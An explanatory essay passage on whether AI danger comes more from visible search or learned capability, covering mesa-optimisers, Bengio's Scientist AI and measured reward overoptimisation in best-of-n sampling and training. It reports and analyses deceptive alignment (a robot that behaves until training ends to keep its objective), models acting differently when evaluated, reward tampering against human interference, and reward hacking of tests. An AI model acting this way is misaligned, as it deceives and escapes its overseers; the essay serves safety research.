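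When Millidge wrote his essay, the best-known language models had learned almost everything by predicting human text, sometimes with brief further training on people's preferences, so he could reasonably treat them as amortised optimisers with a fixed dataset. That premise no longer holds for the leading systems, which also learn from rewards for correct answers, as DeepSeek's model did. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, course notes on training language models, developers now combine such rewards with written marking criteria and train models to use a variety of tools.

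His premise about architecture has weakened too. Each step of a standard language model still has a fixed length, but a reasoning model takes thousands of steps, uses the output of earlier steps in later ones, and can backtrack. Millidge partly anticipated this when he described step-by-step prompting as a very basic form of direct optimisation. Developers have since trained models to be good at step-by-step reasoning.

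In 2022 he thought the most likely form of advanced AI was a hybrid, a mostly amortised system that could also plan, much as people act from habit but think hard about unfamiliar problems. A commenter added that people would build the search outside the network by running a language model in a loop. Both descriptions fit current AI agents.

Millidge revised his view of the risk in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. He wrote that purely amortised models had turned out to be an easy case, and that reinforcement learning during use was creating hybrid agents with new dangers. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* had made a similar complaint in December 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. It described an earlier hope that AI companies would keep getting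 their models' abilities from pure language modelling.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes safe from dangerous systems differently. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating people or by finding actions that bring about a desired result. He puts both planning and reinforcement learning in the second group and considers them ruthless by default. For example, the aim of making a person happy becomes maximising the probability that the person is happy, which forcibly drugging them would achieve.

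Byrnes's division fits the evidence better than the one between search and learning. A network trained to imitate people and a network trained on rewards both store their abilities in their weights, but only the first is modelled on human behaviour. Byrnes's prediction about language models is more doubtful. He believes that they get almost all their abilities from imitation, which can't take them far beyond human knowledge. He thinks any method that does take them further will have to involve selecting for results, and that the ruthlessness will then return.

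To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new science as humanity did, they would need a way to decide which ideas to keep. He argues that only a test of what works could keep them on course for that long, and that its influence would gradually replace that of the original human data. A commenter objected that human inventors also select ideas by results, but have social instincts that restrain them. A model that imitates people well enough might acquire both. Nobody has run an experiment that could settle this. DeepSeek's reasoning model improved greatly during reinforcement learning, which suggests that its abilities don't all come from imitation, though some of the improvement may have come from using existing abilities more reliably.

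### What the argument implies for hybrids

Millidge's reasoning is still useful for a system that combines a learned network with a search, as long as the network stays fixed. With best-of-n sampling, the system can depart from what the network learned, but the number of samples limits how far. Suppose the network gives a particular harmful answer once in a million attempts. The system can return only answers the network generates, so the chance of getting the harmful one is at most *n* in a million, even if the grader scores it above everything else. With a hundred samples, this is 1 in 10,000.

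This protection disappears if the developer trains the network on the answers that the search selects. Suppose the training copies those answers exactly, and the grader always scores the harmful answer highest. The network then gives the harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts after one round of training, 1% of the time after two, 63% after three, and almost always after four. Real training copies less exactly and often penalises large changes, so the rise would be slower. A tree search can increase small probabilities in a similar way within a single answer, because it selects again at every step.

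A developer applying Millidge's argument needs to know whether a system searches, how many candidates it considers, how often it selects among them, and whether the results are used to train the network. A commenter on his 2022 essay proposed directly comparing what happens when the same reward model is used to train a network and when it is used to choose among the network's samples. Experiments of this kind have found that true quality declines differently in the two cases.

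For hybrids that continue to learn, Millidge no longer relies on the system staying near its original data. He thinks developers should test the system after each round of learning, pause it if necessary, and correct any drift with further training or direct changes to its internal activity. He compares this to flying a spacecraft to Mars, which requires measuring and correcting errors along the way because small ones would otherwise grow until it missed by millions of kilometres. He also points out that a simple controller can often steer a much more complicated system, as a thermostat does.

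Turner's argument helps to identify a weakness in the rocket comparison. A rocket doesn't change in ways that make its instruments report the right course, but a model may do something similar if developers train it until it passes their safety tests. The tests then become another grader, and the training will favour any model that passes them, including one that has only learned what the tests measure. FAR AI's analysis suggests that a test is harder to exploit when the training doesn't depend on its result. Developers would therefore need to use some of their tests only to detect problems, never to correct the model.

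## The view that learned capability is the more dangerous source

The opposite view is that people have more control over a search than over what a model has learned. A developer who puts a search program around a model writes that program and can read, limit and stop it. Training produces billions of numbers that nobody wrote or can fully interpret.

### Search that people can inspect

In the evolutionary search for a faster sorting routine, a programmer wrote down the objective, which is to return every test list in the right order as fast as possible. The program logs each routine it tries, along with its score. It stops after a set number of candidates, say a million, and the owner can stop it sooner. Switching off the search leaves only an ordinary language model that suggests changes to code.

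Such a search also works only where its results can be checked. A computer can time a sorting routine in a fraction of a second, but no quick test shows whether a plan for taking over a government would succeed. This keeps brute search out of some of the areas where AI could do the most damage. Software exploits are an important exception, because an attacker can test them easily.

A learned ability has no separate objective that anyone can read. Even for Leela's network, which only plays chess, researchers needed experiments on thousands of puzzles to show that it looks ahead. A learned skill may also carry over to tasks that nobody tested, and it can work where no verifier exists. The owner can shut down the whole model but usually can't turn off a single skill.

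A company can spend computing power on search when customers use a model, or during training to produce a better model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also argues that if companies choose training, policymakers may know less about what the most advanced models can do.

These advantages are smaller than they first appear, because a written objective can still be wrong. If the test lists all have fewer than a thousand entries, the search can select a routine that fails on longer ones. The owner of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump could read its entire objective, and the device might still have thrown his mother into the street.

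A log is also of little use if it is too long for anyone to read. At one minute per candidate, a person working full time would need about eight years to read a million candidates. Software can scan the log faster, but only for problems that someone has thought to look for. Logs are probably most useful after an accident, when investigators know what they want to find.

A budget limits search less as computing gets cheaper. According to *Scaling inference*, OpenAI's o3 model at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, while the cost of running models was falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same amount of search would cost about $3 three years later. Switching off a search also achieves little if a company has already trained a model on the results.

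Even so, anyone who reads the sorting program can learn what it selects for. With a trained network, it is possible that nobody knows.

### How training could produce an optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explained how a network could acquire an aim its developers never chose. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because a person did the searching when designing it. Many trained networks aren't optimisers either, because the training process searched for good weights and the network just applies them.

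But training may also find a network that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective. The developers write only the training objective, not the mesa-objective. The researchers compare this to evolution, though only as an analogy that they don't expect to survive close scrutiny. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes and produced human brains that can plan, but people use those brains to pursue other things, and some decide not to have children.

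They also give a simple model of when training would favour a mesa-optimiser. Let *P* be the total selection effort that training can apply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Suppose the network will face *N* kinds of situation, each needing a completely different response. Training can spend all its effort on tuning those responses, or it can spend part of it, *f*(*x*), on building a network that does *x* bits of search when someone uses it. The effort that goes into each situation is then

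(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Training has to divide its tuning among all *N* kinds of situation, whereas the network can apply its whole search to the one it is in. So an extra bit of internal search is worthwhile if it uses up fewer than *N* bits of tuning. If it uses up 50, it is worthwhile when there are a thousand kinds of situation but not when there are ten. This suggests that the broad training that makes an AI model generally useful also makes internal search more likely. This calculation exaggerates the effect, though, because real situations have a lot in common and a good habit can work in many of them.

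A preference for simple solutions could have the same result. Listing every turn in a very long maze takes more space than describing a general method for solving mazes. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore find the general method, even if it used only one maze.

The Sokoban network later showed that training can indeed produce an internal search. It doesn't follow that the search will have the wrong aim.

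### Why good behaviour may not reveal the aim

Training usually judges a network by its outputs. Let *T* be the training objective and *M* the network's own. Hubinger and colleagues describe the outcome of training as

*θ*\* = the weights *θ* that maximise the average of *T*(*π*),

where *π* is the behaviour that maximises *M* for a network with those weights. Training scores the behaviour and never examines *M* directly. Two networks with different aims get the same score if they behave alike in training.

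Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the door in each of many mazes, and every door is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or to look for red things. In a later maze with a blue door and red furniture, an agent that looks for red things will go to the furniture, though it will navigate the maze as well as before.

Adding blue doors to the training would fix this, but more varied data may not always help. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and anyone who studied the timing could see that the reward depends on the lamp. But an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises light both press the button as often as they can, so selecting on behaviour can't distinguish them.

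*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network to play a video game, rewarding it for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network still went to the end of the level instead of to the coin. A habit of moving towards the end would produce this failure without any internal search. Learned systems can therefore pursue the wrong thing whether or not they are optimisers in Hubinger's sense.

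A capable optimiser raises a further problem, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. For example, a robot might have the objective of reaching corner B in as many runs as possible, while training rewards it for reaching corner A. It makes five runs, and the developers can change its objective only after the first run or the second. If it goes to B in either of those runs, they change its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three runs. A robot that can work this out will do what the developers want until training ends.

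For this to happen, the robot's objective has to cover what happens after the next change to its weights. Otherwise it would go straight to B, and training would correct it. The robot must also have some model of what training selects for and predict that the threat of modification will end. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure what would give a system such an objective, and wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

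Current models come closer to having the necessary knowledge. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. This makes a clean test record weaker evidence of safety. The behaviour doesn't show that the models have an objective that extends across training, since habits learned from rewards or human text could also make a model act differently in tests.

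Hubinger's argument offers some support for visible search. If developers program the search themselves, training is less likely to create another one inside the network. Developers can also train a separate model to predict the reward, so that training selects for accurate predictions rather than any behaviour that happens to score well. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that this model could still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

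### Learning to predict and learning to get results

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the danger comes from particular kinds of learning. In 2025, he and his colleagues argued that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, a wide enough range of possible actions, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Understanding the world provides only the intelligence.

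They explain preference using the example of a classifier, a program that assigns labels to images or other data. If training rewards the classifier only for giving high probability to the correct labels, it favours no outcome. If its developer makes one label count twice as much as another, the classifier has a preference. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A language model that has only learned to predict text has no such preference of its own, but reinforcement learning usually gives it one.

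The paper compares reinforcement learning to training a bear cub with fish. The cub does tricks to get fed, but once grown, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. An AI that has learned that its reward is a number in a computer's memory might likewise get more reward by changing the number than by doing the task. To keep the number high, it would then have to stop people from interfering.

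Bengio and colleagues argue that tampering is the best strategy for a sufficiently capable system that maximises long-term reward. The evidence they cite from real models is limited to weak forms of tampering in artificial tests. Their conclusion also depends on the system learning to aim at reward itself. Hubinger's argument implies that training doesn't determine whether it will, because many other aims would have earned the same reward. So reward-driven training could produce a system that tampers, one with some other unintended aim, or one that works as intended, and the training score wouldn't show which.

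Bengio's group also distrusts imitation, which Byrnes treats as the safer way to train an AI. They think a model that learns to write as people do may pick up human self-preservation and dishonesty along with human knowledge. They therefore don't consider all learning without rewards safe. They want the system to explain why people say things without learning to imitate them.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

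The proposed system, called Scientist AI, would have one component that generates theories to explain its data and another that answers questions using those theories. To answer a question, it would compute

probability of the answer = the sum, over all theories, of (probability of the theory given the data) × (probability of the answer if the theory is true).

A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well and less if it takes longer to state. Each extra bit of length halves its starting probability, so a theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less probable. Nobody can add up all possible theories, so a neural network would have to approximate the answer.

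Averaging makes the system more cautious. Suppose two equally good theories fit the evidence on a new drug. One predicts the drug is harmless, and the other predicts it will kill 10% of patients. Ordinary training might settle on the harmless theory by chance, but averaging their predictions gives a 5% risk of death. A guardrail that blocks any action whose estimated risk is too high could then stop the drug trial.

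The system would also separate claims from facts. If a blog post says that a bank is about to fail, the training data would record only that the author made this claim. The system would treat the claim being true as one possible explanation for the post. This is meant to let people ask what is probably true, whereas a language model might only produce what a person would probably write.

The 2026 version adds a strict rule for training, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. The predictor may learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training must never favour it because of those effects. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail could start a panic that makes the bank fail. If developers rewarded forecasts that turned out to be right after publication, they might select a predictor that causes panics. Under the rule, they couldn't even choose between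 two saved versions by comparing how well each did after release.

The paper proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with a guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. The authors expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, and *C* to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences.

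One of their examples is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to a hundred users, it might have to approve a hundred dangerous replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. A predictor with one false belief, such as that agreeing with a user's delusions is harmless, could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. The share of dangerous predictors might then be closer to 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But they accept that nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice. Experiments could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous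 predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

Hubinger's problem also remains, because a network trained for accuracy could still contain an optimiser with another aim. The group argues that such an optimiser would have to reveal its plans in the system's written explanations or give many coordinated false estimates of harm, which training tends to penalise. They acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs that it can't express in words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio hopes that the system won't lie, though it may withhold what it knows. This is still a prediction, because nobody has yet built such a system at full scale.

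### Turning the predictor into an agent

The main objection to Scientist AI is that anyone could turn it into an agent. A user could list a thousand possible actions, ask which is most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out, tell the system what happened, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025 and noted that a user might create an agent this way by accident, much as the developer in Veedrac's story almost does.

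A predictor can serve as the verifier for a best-of-n search. If it understands politics, it could estimate which plan for taking over a government would work, so the search would no longer need a quick real-world test. Better understanding therefore removes one of the main limits on brute search. The combined system could be dangerous even if the predictor is completely honest and the search program is only a few lines long.

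*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical essay, argues that enough intelligence can lead "trivially" to goals and to a wide range of actions. It calls Bengio's long-term plan "not doable" but supports the short-term plan, which it describes as training a language model to work out what might go wrong with a user's request. The critic is right that intelligence makes an agent easier to build, but this does not show that a predictor would acquire goals without anyone adding them.

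In 2025, Bengio's group proposed using a second copy of the system to check questions and answers for danger, backed by security measures and law. In April 2026, however, Bengio told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had overemphasized that the system was not an agent. He next plans to build an agent by asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that separate, auditable code would handle searching and the use of tools.

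Bengio's position is therefore close to the argument for visible search. His design puts understanding in the learned part and leaves the choice of actions to a program that people can read. If the design works, it would greatly reduce the risk that the system has a hidden aim.

The design would do much less about people with harmful aims, since they could remove the guardrail. Fortune (2026) reported Bengio's warning that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". He told Wiblin that he now thinks an AI-powered dictatorship is probably more likely than a loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the latter. Wiblin's introduction to the interview mentions critics who doubt that the design would be so sound in practice or could be ready in time. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a system on the scale of the leading models would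 cost billions.

The design also needs a definition of harm for the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition good enough to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They say that theirs doesn't have to be perfect, because the choice of definition affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. But an agent puts optimisation pressure on the definition when it searches thousands of actions for one that achieves its goal and passes the guardrail. The agent is in the same position as Turner's planner, which finds the plans that its grader misjudges.

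Harm could also build up from answers that each pass the check. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the odds of a disaster by up to 1%. If 500 answers each raised the odds by 1%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 145-fold. The 2026 paper therefore requires developers to do a separate check of the risk from the whole series of answers, and it leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work.

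## What selecting on a flawed score does to the result

A search like the one Turner's diamond planner runs tends to pick candidates that its score overrates. Researchers can partly calculate how much damage this does, and they have also measured it.

The score in such a system is a proxy score, a number that stands in for what people want. Selection pressure is how strongly a process favours candidates with a high proxy score. More pressure often improves the results at first, but the proxy score can keep rising while true quality falls, a stage called overoptimisation. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

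### How far best-of-n sampling moves a model

Researchers often measure selection pressure by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose a model produces an output *y* with probability *π*(*y*), and the same model with selection produces it with probability *π*′(*y*). Then

KL = the average of ln(*π*′(*y*) / *π*(*y*)) over the outputs that selection returns.

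The unit is the nat, and zero nats means that selection has changed nothing.

Best-of-n sampling has a simple formula. Give every possible output a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that score below it. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of *n* samples has rank *u* with density *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an output at rank *u* by *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln(*n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹) is ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u*, which is −1/*n* for the best of *n* samples. This gives

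KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The result is 1.84 nats for 16 samples, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3 nats.

The formula is exact only if the model never produces the same output twice. Many papers had used it without this condition until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model with two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the model draws, but the formula gives 5.91 for a thousand samples. They also showed that if no output has a probability above *δ*, the formula is too high by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)*δ*. With 16 samples and no output likelier than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is accurate for long written answers, which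 rarely repeat word for word, but can be far too high for yes-or-no questions.

### A cap on how likely any output can become

Beirami and colleagues also give the exact probability of each output under best-of-n sampling, and a useful safety limit follows from it. Let *F* be the chance that one sample scores no higher than *y*, and let *G* be the chance that it scores lower. If no two outputs have the same score, *F* − *G* is the model's own probability of producing *y*. The system returns *y* when all *n* samples score no higher than *y* and at least one of them is *y*, so

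*π*′(*y*) = *F*ⁿ − *G*ⁿ = (*F* − *G*)(*F*ⁿ⁻¹ + *F*ⁿ⁻²*G* + … + *G*ⁿ⁻¹) ≤ *n* · *π*(*y*).

The last step works because the second bracket contains *n* terms, none larger than 1. Best-of-*n* sampling therefore makes any output at most *n* times as likely as it is under the base model, however bad the score is. So the average harm, on any scale, is at most *n* times the base model's.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed deliberately building this kind of limit into AI systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced her work with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, ranks the available actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. If the actions come from a distribution of what people would do, the quantilizer takes each action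 at most 1/*q* times as often as people would.

A quantilizer with *q* = 1/100 has the same cap as best-of-100 sampling but selects slightly harder. On average, its choice beats 99.5% of the base model's outputs, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100. Its KL divergence from the base model is 4.61 nats, compared with 3.62. Safety depends on the base distribution in both cases, because the cap only limits how much selection can multiply the harm already in that distribution.

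The cap weakens quickly when a developer keeps training the model on its own best-of-n answers, as in the earlier example. After *g* rounds of exact copying with the same score, an output can be up to *n*ᵍ times likelier than at the start. Five rounds of best-of-16 equal one round of best-of-1,048,576, so the cap no longer restricts an output that began at one in a million. This takes the developer 80 samples per question instead of about a million. Evolutionary program search also selects in every round, and its changes can produce programs that the original model would practically never write.

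### How true quality rises and falls

The cap covers the worst case but doesn't predict how good the typical result will be. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model from the now very old GPT-3 series against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

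The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

Here *α* reflects how much selection helps at first, and *β* how quickly the proxy's flaws undo the benefit. Both values depend on the method, and *β* is smaller for larger proxy models. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

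Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. Best-of-n sampling peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and loses all of its gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) and loses all of its gain at *e* times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Measured by KL divergence, reinforcement learning therefore looks more forgiving than best-of-n sampling when optimization goes past the peak.

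For the same proportional increase in effort, measured in samples or training steps, a modest overshoot can do far more damage in training than in best-of-n sampling. Suppose best-of-n sampling peaks at 100 samples. According to the curve, tripling the number to 300 would lose only 2% of the gain, and losing all of it would take about 5 million samples. In Gao and colleagues' training runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew in proportion to the steps. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700, and by step 3,000 the model would be worse than before training. Both peaks are invented for illustration, and in practice developers can watch for a decline and stop.

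Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for the same effect. At equal proxy scores, the methods' results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Penalizing KL divergence during training had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. A larger language model gained less from optimization against the proxy but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

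Random error in the score can't fully explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Each extra point of proxy score then adds, on average,

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

points of true quality. If the variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Selection on such a score is wasteful but never harmful. For quality to fall, the score must be wrong in a particular way for the answers that selection favours. Gao and colleagues think that this mostly happens when selection reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

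They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might fail for models that can. Replacing the proxy during training might delay the decline. If a developer divides training into *k* equal stages and collects fresh judgements for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of *βd* ln *k*. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same across stages, an assumption they did not test.

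### How much selection a score can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of data behind the score, which the 2022 curves didn't include as an explicit term. Suppose the proxy has learned from *M* comparisons between answers, and the selection can use at most *K* nats. In their simplified model, where true quality follows a normal distribution, the average gain satisfies

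gain ≤ *σ* √(2 · min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*aM*))).

Here *σ* is the spread of true quality among the answers, and *a* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. When *K* is small, the amount of selection pressure limits the gain. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, the amount anyone can learn from the comparisons limits the gain instead, so more pressure can't increase it.

The useful amount of pressure therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. For best-of-n sampling, *K* is about ln *n* − 1, so the worthwhile number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer who increases the samples a hundredfold without collecting more comparisons may gain nothing or start to overoptimise.

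To test the theory, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and looked for the best result among up to 8,192 samples per question. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for ln *M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. The difference between the first two was too small to clearly favor either, though √(ln *M*) did significantly better with the larger proxies. On either curve, the gain grows slowly with more data. √(ln *M*) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this 500-fold increase.

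The same relationship held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n sampling with exponential tilting, which multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(*b* × score) for some constant *b*, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce this distribution if it worked perfectly. They calculated the effect by reweighting answers they already had, without training a model. Their result suggests that the different curves of 2022 reflect how real training uses up KL divergence, and that ideal training would behave much like sampling. Both studies used a gold model in place of people.

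### Stopping early and selecting with caution

If true quality has a peak, a developer can try to stop there. Suppose quality rises steadily with the proxy's ranking, from 0 for the lowest-ranked answer to 0.95 at the 95th percentile, but the top 5% are worthless tricks. The average quality of the best of *n* samples is then

*n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

| Samples | Average rank by the proxy | Average true quality |
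|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

In this example, a score that is correct for 95% of answers is reliable for selecting among no more than four samples. The proxy doesn't reveal the problem, because results keep improving by its measure as samples are added.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that, under standard assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once as *n* grows. It may rise and then fall, as in the table, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem allows for a score that never causes a decline.

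The peak is fairly easy to find because there can be only one. Their method, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores and calculates the number of samples at which drawing more stops helping. It can also tune a softened version of best-of-n sampling, which draws *n* answers and then chooses among them by softmax. In one experiment, the researchers made a proxy wrong about the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned softmax gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the answer with the highest proxy score.

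Softmax did little for Turner's planner in the earlier example because the fake diamonds had an enormous score. Khalaf and colleagues prevent such large leads by converting the scores to ranks between 0 and 1. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that softening helps most when the proxy is poor. But HedgeTune needs some true scores to find the right setting. A developer can get these by paying experts to mark a few thousand answers, except on tasks where nobody can tell a good answer from one that is merely convincing.

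Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried to avoid choosing answers whose scores may be unreliable. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions tend to be poor on unusual answers, a sign that the reward model's scores for those answers may be unreliable too. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score before choosing an answer. This is a form of pessimism, which means assuming the worst about options that a system knows little about.

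They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
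| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, using only the reward model to choose among 512 answers cut accuracy to a tenth of its peak. Caution reduced the decline on every test, although its network was trained only on GSM8K problems. On the two harder tests, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best.

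Some of this improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues suggest that the answer looked unusual because it wasn't in the required format. Caution also has a drawback when people use search to find something new, since a correct answer that isn't like typical ones will lose points too.

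### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

A test suite usually gives each program a pass or a fail, and its errors have a different effect. Suppose each candidate has a probability *p* of being right. The verifier accepts every right answer, but also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. It then accepts a right candidate with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, so

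chance that an accepted answer is right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For a verifier that wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand, this gives:

| Chance that a candidate is right | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 9% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but the number of wrong candidates for every right one changes. More sampling doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are right, because the number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. To make 99% of accepted answers right in the bottom row, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in a million.

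Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for *n* samples when the system returns a random accepted candidate. With *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*, the chance of accepting any one candidate, the system returns a right answer with probability

(*p*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ).

In the bottom row, a thousand samples give a right answer 6% of the time, a wrong one 61% of the time, and no answer the rest of the time. Ten thousand samples give a right answer 9% of the time and a wrong one 91% of the time. With a perfect verifier, ten thousand samples would find a right answer 63% of the time and never return a wrong one.

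Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this ceiling in programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide whether the code was correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

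They found that accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. The researchers also tried a scoring rule that gave one point for a correct program and subtracted four for an accepted but faulty one. Under this rule, all four models they tested did best with five attempts or fewer, even if computation was free. Easy tasks get an accepted answer within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where *p* is low and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty for a faulty program is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

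A stronger model's wrong answers can also be harder for a verifier to catch. Among 17 models on the HumanEval programming tasks, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the weakest model's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues, because if a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, then at these rates 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are right, compared with 88% of the weak model's. But Iyengar's result does mean that a verifier tested on one model may be much less reliable with the next.

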